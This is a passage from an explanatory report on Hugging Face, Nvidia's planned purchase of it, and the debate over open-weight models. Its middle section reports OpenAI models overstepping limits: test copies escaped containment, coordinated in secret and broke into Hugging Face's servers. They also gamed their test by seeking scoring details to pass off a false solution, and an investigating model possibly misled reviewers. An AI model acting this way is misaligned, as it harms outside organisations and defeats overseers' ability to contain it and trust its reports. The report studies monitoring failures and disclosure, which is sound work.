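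*Economies of Open Intelligence* gives a lower figure for an earlier period. It covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download per person per model per day, and its main results exclude downloads of models more than a year old because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody is really using.

For models created in the last year of the study, the shares were as follows.

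| Supplier | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Individuals with no known affiliation | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 23.8% |
| Chinese organisations | 17.1% |
| American organisations | 15.8% |

The gap between 17.1% and 41% may reflect differences in counting more than growth. The most downloaded supplier in the study's ranking, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which mostly repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. If someone downloads its version of Alibaba's Qwen, one analyst may credit the download to lmstudio-community and another to China. In the study, 57.6% of downloads went to individuals and online groups. If about two fifths of those were adapted Chinese models, the Chinese share would be 41% without any growth. Delangue's method isn't public, so this calculation can only illustrate how far apart the two figures really are.

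The study measures concentration by squaring each supplier's share of downloads and adding the results, so the total is higher when a few suppliers dominate. Ten suppliers with 10% each give 0.1, while one with 50% and fifty with 1% each give about 0.26. By this measure, downloads became much less concentrated after 2021. Google, Meta and OpenAI once received 40 to 60% of them, but by 2025 more than half went to developers outside the top 20. Concentration started to rise again in 2025, mainly because of DeepSeek and Qwen.

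The growth of repackagers makes the platform more important for safety. If DeepSeek finds a fault and corrects its model, people who downloaded a repackaged version may never hear about it. Uploaders often state which model theirs is based on, so Hugging Face could send a warning to many of the derived repositories at once, which no developer is as well placed to do. Download counts are only a rough guide to how many people such a warning would reach, because one company may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers.

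### Nvidia's offer and its promises

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion in shares is set aside to retain employees. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at about $150 million, so Nvidia is paying about 86 times revenue, which suggests it mainly values the platform's position.

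Hugging Face previously spread its ownership among competitors. Its 2023 investors included the rival chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, and the cloud providers Google and Amazon. In late 2025 it reportedly rejected a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it didn't want one dominant investor, but less than a year later it agreed to have a single owner.

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to the whole industry, that people will be able to upload and download the models they choose, and that the platform will keep supporting other companies' chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also promised that Nvidia computing power "will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face". Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks executives' promises, notes that Nvidia included the first three promises in a filing to American securities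 regulators but left out the fourth. Huang made the fourth promise in the announcement on Nvidia's blog and on a personal social media account.

This difference briefly looked important in November. Huang, who had made the fourth promise, resigned on the 11th and for some days had no post at the company. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and Huang returned to work on 1 December. A written commitment by the company would have been less exposed to a change of leadership.

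### What the promises leave out

A company can favour its own products without requiring anyone to use them. If the button for running a model on the Hub offered Nvidia chips first and put an AMD option two menus further down, most people would use Nvidia. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) identifies this kind of steering as the thing to watch. In December EconoTimes described a stronger commitment, under which the platform would not prioritise Nvidia's hardware over competing chips.

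Even that commitment covers only hardware. Nvidia has also published more than 500 models on the Hub, which compete with other developers' models for attention. In his announcement, Huang promises to keep supporting models "from every model builder" but doesn't mention search results or the trending list. The Next Web (2026) suggests judging Nvidia by whether models and tools for rival chips remain as easy to publish and find as they are now. Outsiders could test this by recording search results before the sale closes and repeating the searches a year later.

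Nvidia would also learn about its competitors. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* points out that downloads show which kinds of model are becoming popular, often months before customers order the chips to run them. AMD would not have this information. Some companies also keep unreleased work in private repositories, and the promises don't specify which Nvidia employees could see information about those repositories.

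### Why the owner matters for accountability

After the sale, Hugging Face would sometimes have to handle user reports about its owner's models, whereas the models reported today are generally other people's. If researchers found a serious fault in a popular Nvidia model, a Hugging Face employee would have to decide whether to add a warning, lower its ranking or remove it. The same employee might decide how to treat a model from a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. These decisions are already hard for outsiders to check because Hugging Face publishes little about removals, and a conflict of interest would make that secrecy harder to justify.

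The sale could also affect what the public learns about accidents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face was an independent company with no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as 鲍 notes in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. After the sale, a similar break-in would involve a company Nvidia owns and one it has invested in, so Nvidia might prefer to settle the matter quietly.

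Researchers also depend on the platform's cooperation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used Hugging Face's internal download records, which are more precise than the public ones. An owner could stop sharing such data without breaking any of the four promises, but outsiders would then find it harder to measure whether Nvidia's models were gaining from the sale.

Nvidia would arguably be a more responsible owner than a small private company. It can afford far more security staff than a business with $150 million in revenue, and the fake Privacy Filter suggests that Hugging Face needs them. As a listed company, Nvidia must also tell investors about serious risks, and it could pay for damage that would bankrupt Hugging Face. One of Huang's stated reasons for the purchase is that Nvidia's engineers and infrastructure can improve the platform's reliability, safety and evaluation of models.

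Hugging Face defends its sale to Nvidia by saying that Nvidia shares its aims. Huang says that Delangue proposed the sale, and Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face as calling Nvidia "the perfect home for us". Delangue says that the platform will remain independent and work with any company's chips. HotHardware's *It's Official* contrasts the sale with Delangue's earlier statement that the "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI". The sale is consistent with that statement if the bigger danger is a few closed laboratories controlling the best models, but it still gives more power to the company that already dominates AI chips.

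Nvidia's commercial interests make some of its promises more believable than others. It sells more chips when more people run open models, whoever made them, so it has good reason to keep hosting DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. It doesn't have that same reason to host models that people run on AMD's chips, or to keep its search ranking from favoring its own models. A binding commitment would be most useful in those two areas, and the merger review gives the American government a chance to ask for one.

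### The Justice Department's inquiry

On 28 October Reuters reported that the Justice Department was asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition. Officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use the platform to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department and Nvidia declined to comment, and Hugging Face did not respond. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, but CNBC separately confirmed that the inquiry exists.

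The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials are also looking at its earlier purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software assigns work to the processors in supercomputers. That purchase raised a similar worry, and Nvidia also promised to keep access open then, so its treatment of SchedMD's users may be the best available evidence of how it would treat Hugging Face's. Nvidia is also discussing buying Reflection, the developer of Beam, or investing more in it. Nvidia could end up owning the main distribution platform and one of the better-known American models on it, as well as supplying the chips.

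Regulators have stopped Nvidia before. Its $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm collapsed in 2022, after American and European authorities objected to one of Arm's customers owning a company that its competitors also relied on. Hugging Face is in a similar position, since AMD, Google and Amazon all work with it. A developer who dislikes Nvidia's management can upload the same weights to another site fairly easily, though, whereas a chipmaker can't quickly replace Arm's designs. But users would have to move too, and most of them go to Hugging Face because everyone else does.

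The US Justice Department's inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to no action. As of 29 October, the department had not publicly challenged Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face or issued a "second request", the formal demand for documents that begins a longer review (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it. Delangue said the upheaval in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed the plan.

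## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they left their restricted environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Both companies later described the event publicly, so readers can compare how a closed laboratory and an open platform disclosed the same facts.

The intrusion involved an experimental model that OpenAI used only for research and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to customers. OpenAI was running many copies of each without some of the safeguards in customers' versions, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the copies involved were of the research model, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated the intrusion for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

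### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the intrusion. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees a model using the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | 14 before |
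| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident; the tests resume two days later | 6 before |
| 11 July | The models enter Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source | 5 after |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | 6 after |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems | 8 after |
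| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 10 after |
| 28 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | 17 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs | 46 after |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days after it began, and OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement five days after that. OpenAI took only a day to do so once it had connected its models with the intrusion. Most of its delay came from not noticing what the models were doing. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask about its own data, it still didn't know that its models were responsible.

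The delay is much longer when counted from the first warning signs. OpenAI disclosed its part 24 days after the June alert and 56 days after the team saw a model on the internet. In May, that team had seen a restriction fail that was supposed to keep the models away from other people's computers, though it couldn't have known what would happen in July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not understand how the models had been communicating with each other, or why it mattered. The tests were running again four days before the models reached Hugging Face.

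Hugging Face was not especially quick to react either. The intrusion spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. This suggests that staff did not see some of that weekend's warnings promptly.

### What the two companies published

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of noticing the intruder. The company admitted that flaws in its own software had let the intruder in, and that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. It had found no tampering with the public models on its site, but did not yet know whether the intrusion had affected customers' data or which AI model was behind it. It reported the matter to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords.

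OpenAI's August report states that the models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, which Hugging Face's first post did not mention. Hugging Face was still assessing the damage when it wrote the post, so it may not have known. Early disclosure risks such omissions, but it also gave users a chance to protect their accounts while the investigation continued.

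Twelve days later Hugging Face published a much fuller, 23-page account, which Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to it but had by then added only seven bullet points to its own announcement.

In that announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models were responsible and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping them. It did not mention the warning signs in May and June. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it gave no date, so readers couldn't tell that the team's alert had come three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. OpenAI first called the research model "pre-release", but a week later it said it had never intended to release the model.

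On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details about the intrusion, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, described a meeting with OpenAI's executives. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue had asked them to release the details so that others could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences.

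OpenAI's full report came 36 days after its first announcement, compared with 12 days for Hugging Face, though OpenAI had the harder task of reconstructing months of activity by many models. In the report, OpenAI admits that it already had a tool that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on these tests. It calculates that the tool's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

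The report also says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, says "should have" instead, which is a stronger admission of fault.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's 37-page report did not include the instructions researchers had given the models, the messages the models had left for one another, or any code. Hugging Face's report did print lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's summary quotes several of the messages, however, and Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions in general terms.

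More seriously, the report doesn't explain why staff let the test continue after the June alert, or why the team that saw a model on the internet in May didn't get the tests stopped. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled these early signs. The safety reasons for leaving attack code out of a public report don't apply to an account of who decided what.

### What the outside investigators could see

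OpenAI gave Wijk and two colleagues unusually good access and did not pay them for the work. They spent six days at its offices, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records of what individual copies of the models had done, including their written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 copies, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of these copies joined the attack on Hugging Face.

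In July, OpenAI wrote that the models were trying to get the answers to their hacking test from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the models had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mostly looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could make a false solution look real. OpenAI's summary of 26 August is partly consistent with this finding, but its technical report of the same day still describes an attempt to steal solutions. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers secret would not have been enough to prevent the intrusion.

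OpenAI chose the period under investigation and agreed the seven questions with the investigators, adding one of them itself. It could also remove any information that was not already public. The investigators state that, apart from the cuts they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of those cuts, made for intellectual property reasons, concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. Competition therefore limited what the public could learn even about an accident that had harmed another company.

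The agreed questions did not cover the events of May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. No independent investigator has publicly examined why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise the records. They warn that Sol made mistakes and often took the side of the models it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them. They saw no case of this, but were not confident they would have noticed one.

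The investigators could not run the research model themselves. If a similar accident happened during testing at Moonshot or Zhipu, outsiders would depend just as much on the company's records, because open-weight developers also keep their models private until release.

### Why commercial models refused to read the logs

After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had done from logs of more than 17,000 events, so it decided to use AI to analyse them. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

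The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code. An attacker asking a model for help might submit the same material, so a filter that examines only the text has little basis for distinguishing an investigator from an attacker. If the provider loosens the filter to help investigators, it also helps attackers, unless it has another way to tell them apart.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. The model reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that Hugging Face didn't have to send the logs, which contained stolen credentials, to another company.

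Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the logs after detecting the intrusion, but some press accounts wrongly credit the model with the detection itself. Hugging Face's disclosure describes a monitoring system that used a language model to sort security alerts, and it doesn't name that model. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, refers more loosely to a Chinese model "offering a defensive solution", which is a fair description of the investigation but could suggest to readers that GLM-5.2 caught the intruder. OpenAI's July announcement makes a smaller error in saying that Hugging Face used "their own open-source models", since Zhipu made GLM-5.2.

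Closed laboratories can partly remedy such refusals by checking who a customer is and giving approved security staff a model with looser filters. OpenAI already had a programme of this kind and added Hugging Face to it after the intrusion. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have been able to use OpenAI's models on the logs. It would still have had to send its stolen credentials to an outside company and depend on that company's approval. It would also have been giving the evidence to the company whose models had broken in, before either company knew those models were responsible.

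### The lessons each side drew

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. The refused analysis is good evidence for this advice. Willison considers the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. But this was one incident, at a company with plenty of hardware and AI expertise. A hospital or a small business could not easily have set up GLM-5.2 during an attack, and might have to rely on a security firm. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

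Delangue concluded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Events in May give this view some support. OpenAI reported that its models were already using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials that month and had created a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no link between this activity and the July intrusion. But if it had investigated at the time and told Hugging Face, the platform would have had about six weeks to prepare. The Open Alignment team that Hugging Face announced in September is based on the same argument.

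But a warning would have been enough for that. Publishing the research model's weights would not have protected Hugging Face, and would have given everyone else the same hacking ability. The case is a stronger argument for sharing safety findings than for sharing weights.

OpenAI's main lesson was that it had to contain and monitor its models better. It also predicted that other companies' models, "including open-source ones", would soon be as capable. It gave no date or supporting data, but the AI Security Institute's later results for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro are consistent with this prediction. These results come from simulations, not from attacks on a company that is defending itself, so they don't prove that Kimi could have carried out the July intrusion.

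If an open-weight model can carry out a similar intrusion, stopping it will be harder. OpenAI ended the tests once it understood what was happening, restricted access to the research model's weights, and had stopped all use of the model by 25 July. No developer could restrict or stop the use of downloaded copies in this way. The model also would not have to escape, because the person running it could connect it to the internet and choose a target.

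After the intrusion, OpenAI also tested how much its ordinary safeguards would have helped. It reported that the instructions and software ChatGPT normally uses could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside systems during the hacking test by a factor of more than 100. Someone who downloads a model can add similar protections, but an attacker has no reason to.

The cost of computing would hold back some attackers. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of copies and let some work for days, with far more computing power than the versions its customers use. A small criminal group would struggle to pay for that, and a company renting out the processors might notice. A government would have less trouble, and the cost is likely to fall.

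GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because no provider could refuse the company's requests. A more capable open-weight model would be useful to an attacker for the same reason. The July intrusion showed the benefit but only suggests how large the danger could become. It is not evidence that closed models are safer, since both of the models that broke in were under a closed laboratory's control.

### Disclosure without an outside victim

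OpenAI might have published much less if its models had damaged only its own systems. The closest comparison is the incident of 5 July, when staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI responsibly reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day but did not tell the public. Companies seldom announce such incidents. The public learned of it only in August, after the intrusion into Hugging Face had drawn attention to OpenAI's tests.

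By the time OpenAI found the connection, it also had little to gain from silence. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and reported it to the police. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said its own investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might well have identified OpenAI without help.

OpenAI eventually disclosed things that Hugging Face could not have discovered. Its August report describes how models took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, and OpenAI let outsiders read the models' reasoning. OpenAI published the report even though it showed competitors what an unreleased model could do.

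Anthropic's behaviour is also somewhat encouraging. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records within days of OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. One company's disclosure can evidently lead another to look for its own failures. But Anthropic's cases had outside victims too, so they don't show what a laboratory does when a failure affects nobody else.

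OpenAI would probably have disclosed less, and later, without Hugging Face. It might have described the escape in a model card or a research paper, as developers often do with odd behaviour in tests. It would have been much less likely to publish a dated list of its own missed warnings or invite investigators in within weeks. The reporting duties in California and Europe might not have required it to do more.

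### The European inquiries

The European Commission heard about the incidents before the public did. Officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately, according to a news story carried by Euronext. The story appeared shortly before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was also adding 38 people to its AI Office, which supervises these companies.

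The Commission's first formal step was to send questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiry into the two laboratories public. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office was asking leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

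The Commission may lack the authority to punish the intrusion, since the AI Act's exemption for research and testing might cover the escaped models. MLex (2026) reported in September that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exemption.

If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time, it is harder to exempt than the research model, though it played a much smaller part. The Commission could also focus on OpenAI's precautions instead of the break-in. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

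The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. It could do so that month or wait until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had affected any organisations based in the EU.

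A formal investigation could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's annual sales. The Commission could also obtain evidence that OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood had excluded. It reserves the right to interview a company's employees, so it could ask OpenAI's staff why they let the tests continue in June.

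## The dispute over rules for open models

In July 2026 two events gave American officials new reasons to consider restricting open-weight models. On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web programming, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Those models were closed, but *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that many people in the industry think open models are only three to six months behind closed ones.

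Between the two events, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the government might ban the leading Chinese models. A ban could seriously hurt American companies that build on these models, host them or sell the hardware to run them.

### The letter and the alliance

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter urging the government not to prohibit open weights. Microsoft coordinated it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the original letter, in which the signatories argue that open models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think that defenders need models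 as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, and to pay for shared datasets and tests.

The letter defends distillation as a normal technique and treats unlawful copying of closed models as a separate problem. This distinction probably made it easier for OpenAI to sign, since the company had been warning politicians about distillation that same week.

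Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members build and share open tools for cybersecurity. Microsoft contributed a system in which several AI agents look for software flaws and debate whether the flaws are real, and IBM and Red Hat contributed digitally signed software patches. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

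The table is based on the signatures in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which numbered more than 270 by 3 August, and on Nvidia's list of more than 120 alliance partners.

| Company | What it mainly sells | Letter | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Original signatory | Leader |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Original signatory | Partner |
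| Hugging Face | Model hosting and related services | Original signatory | Partner |
| Mistral | Open and closed models | Original signatory | Partner |
| Meta | Advertising | Original signatory | Not listed |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | Signed later | Partner |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models | Signed later | Not listed |
| OpenAI | Closed models | Signed later | Not listed |
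| Anthropic | Closed models | Did not sign | Not listed |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek | Open-weight models | Did not sign | Not listed |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* states that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That is only roughly right, because Meta's Muse models were still closed in July and Mistral had kept the weights of its Medium 3 model private. The letter doesn't mention China, although the threatened ban was aimed at Chinese models.

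### Concentrated power

Clément Delangue and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face regard concentrated power as the main danger from AI, and open models as a check on that power. If three or four companies control the best models, they can decide what everyone else may do with them, and one company's mistake or change of policy affects all its customers. A customer who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it whatever the company decides. In an interview with Hall, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

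This is a strong argument for having good open models, but it doesn't follow that developers should publish every model. An open model a few months behind the best closed one still gives customers an alternative. Open weights also do little to reduce concentration in hardware, since most people who run a large model still need Nvidia chips.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic also fears concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he writes that his greatest worry is that a government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant to this danger whether Chinese developers publish their weights, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the army.

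### Testing every capable model

Amodei's second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He accepts that open weights may make these risks worse, but says that Anthropic has never advocated banning them. Banning American businesses from using them wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

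He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would show whether a particular open model is too dangerous, so nobody would have to decide in advance whether all open models are. He also wants the government to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop large-scale distillation.

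Amodei agrees with the letter about competition and customer control, but he doesn't agree that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. The letter's argument works better for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes repair it within days. The signatories take their examples from cybersecurity and don't discuss biological weapons.

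### Treating irreversible releases more strictly

Others think the rules should be stricter for open weights because nobody can undo their release. Perrigo attributes this worry to AI safety advocates, and the framework Zhipu helped write also recommends lower risk limits for open models.

Suppose a government test wrongly passes one dangerous model in twenty. If the model is closed and its developer discovers the mistake after two weeks, the public is exposed for two weeks. If the model is open and people keep using downloaded copies for two years, the exposure lasts about fifty times as long. A regulator who wanted the same expected harm from both would need a much more reliable test for the open model or a stricter limit on its abilities.

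Delay has a drawback too, since defenders and researchers have to wait for a model that may turn out to be safe. Published weights may become less dangerous over time as people repair the flaws that a model could exploit. These are reasons to delay some releases rather than prohibit them.

In practice this position is close to Amodei's. If testers examine each model as an attacker could use it, they will test a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place and an open one with its safeguards removed. An open model would then fail more often than an equally capable closed one, even though the same rule applies to both.

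Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* opposes both banning Chinese models and doing nothing about them. It calls for the government to gather better evidence about the risks first.

### Do safety rules protect the closed laboratories?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accuses the closed laboratories of seeking regulatory capture, meaning government rules that protect them from competitors. In July he wrote that the leading ones "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies had proposed banning open models. The source didn't name the laboratories, but the claim would conflict with Amodei's denial if Anthropic was one of them.

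Closed laboratories would clearly gain if their cheapest competitors disappeared. Krikorian also finds it notable that the loudest safety arguments came just as models became cheap, though he says this isn't evidence of a conspiracy. The timing is weak evidence anyway, because Krikorian himself reports that Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", long before open models were three months behind closed ones.

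Amodei rejected a ban that would have helped his company. But Anthropic gave up less than it might seem, because his other two proposals would slow the same Chinese competitors at an earlier stage by depriving them of chips and of answers from American models.

Another test of the charge is whether Anthropic supports rules that would burden it. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's choice is hard to explain as pure self-protection, although a large company can pay for such tests more easily than a small one.

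By contrast, Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft would make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and that it looks like business interests winning out over safety. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

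Sacks worries about rules too strict for small competitors to meet, whereas Hashim objects to a rule too weak to restrain Anthropic itself. Both would be regulatory capture. Exempting small developers would address Sacks's concern, but addressing Hashim's would require a tougher standard for large ones.

The charge is most convincing against a ban on Chinese models, which would place no burden on closed laboratories and barely affect attackers, and much less convincing against tests that apply only to very capable models. Even with such tests, much depends on who designs them, since a requirement to monitor users would exclude every open-weight model.

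### Does openness serve the companies that sell computing?

Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because a hospital that spends less on access to a model has more left for the hardware to run one. Closed laboratories also buy enormous numbers of chips, so Nvidia doesn't need open models to make money. But a few giant customers can bargain over prices or design their own chips, which thousands of smaller ones can't do. The letter's request for more computing power for startups and researchers would also probably increase Nvidia's orders, while Amodei's proposal to keep chips out of China would reduce them.

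Chip sales don't explain most of the signatures, however. Of the 25 original signatories, only Nvidia, Dell, Microsoft and IBM are large sellers of chips, servers or cloud computing. Box, Replit, Perplexity and ServiceNow sell software that uses AI models, so they benefit when models get cheaper. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in companies like these. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation supported open software for decades before language models became a business. The letter mainly represents buyers of AI, who share the public's interest in low prices.

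Neither Google nor OpenAI was an original signatory, and they had less to gain than most. Signing also required little of them, because both already publish smaller open models and the letter doesn't ask them to publish their best ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic, which had no large open-weight business to defend, as the most prominent company that refused.

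These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Nvidia is right that Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, and Amodei is right that nobody can withdraw such a model once it is published.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Latest known status | Whom it burdens most | Effect on weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House review before release | Voluntary, in place since August | American closed laboratories | None |
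| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, not law | The largest developers | None unless it restricts hosting or use |
| Amodei's plan | Outline published 30 November | American laboratories with the strongest models | None |
| Ban on Chinese models | Not adopted by mid-October | Chinese developers and their American users | Could stop open commercial use, but not private use |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | Lifted on 30 June | Anthropic | Would not have worked on copies |
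| China's export controls | Draft | Chinese developers | Exempts technology already public |

### Testing before release

The American government reviews some models before release, but only if their developers agree. A White House framework from August lets companies submit closed models for review on agreed security terms. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the government doesn't plan to publish the framework, which states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

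The framework is more lenient toward open-weight developers than Amodei's proposal would be. It came less than two weeks after the letter, but the timing doesn't show that the letter caused it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed laboratories dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thinks the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a boost that the government doesn't want.

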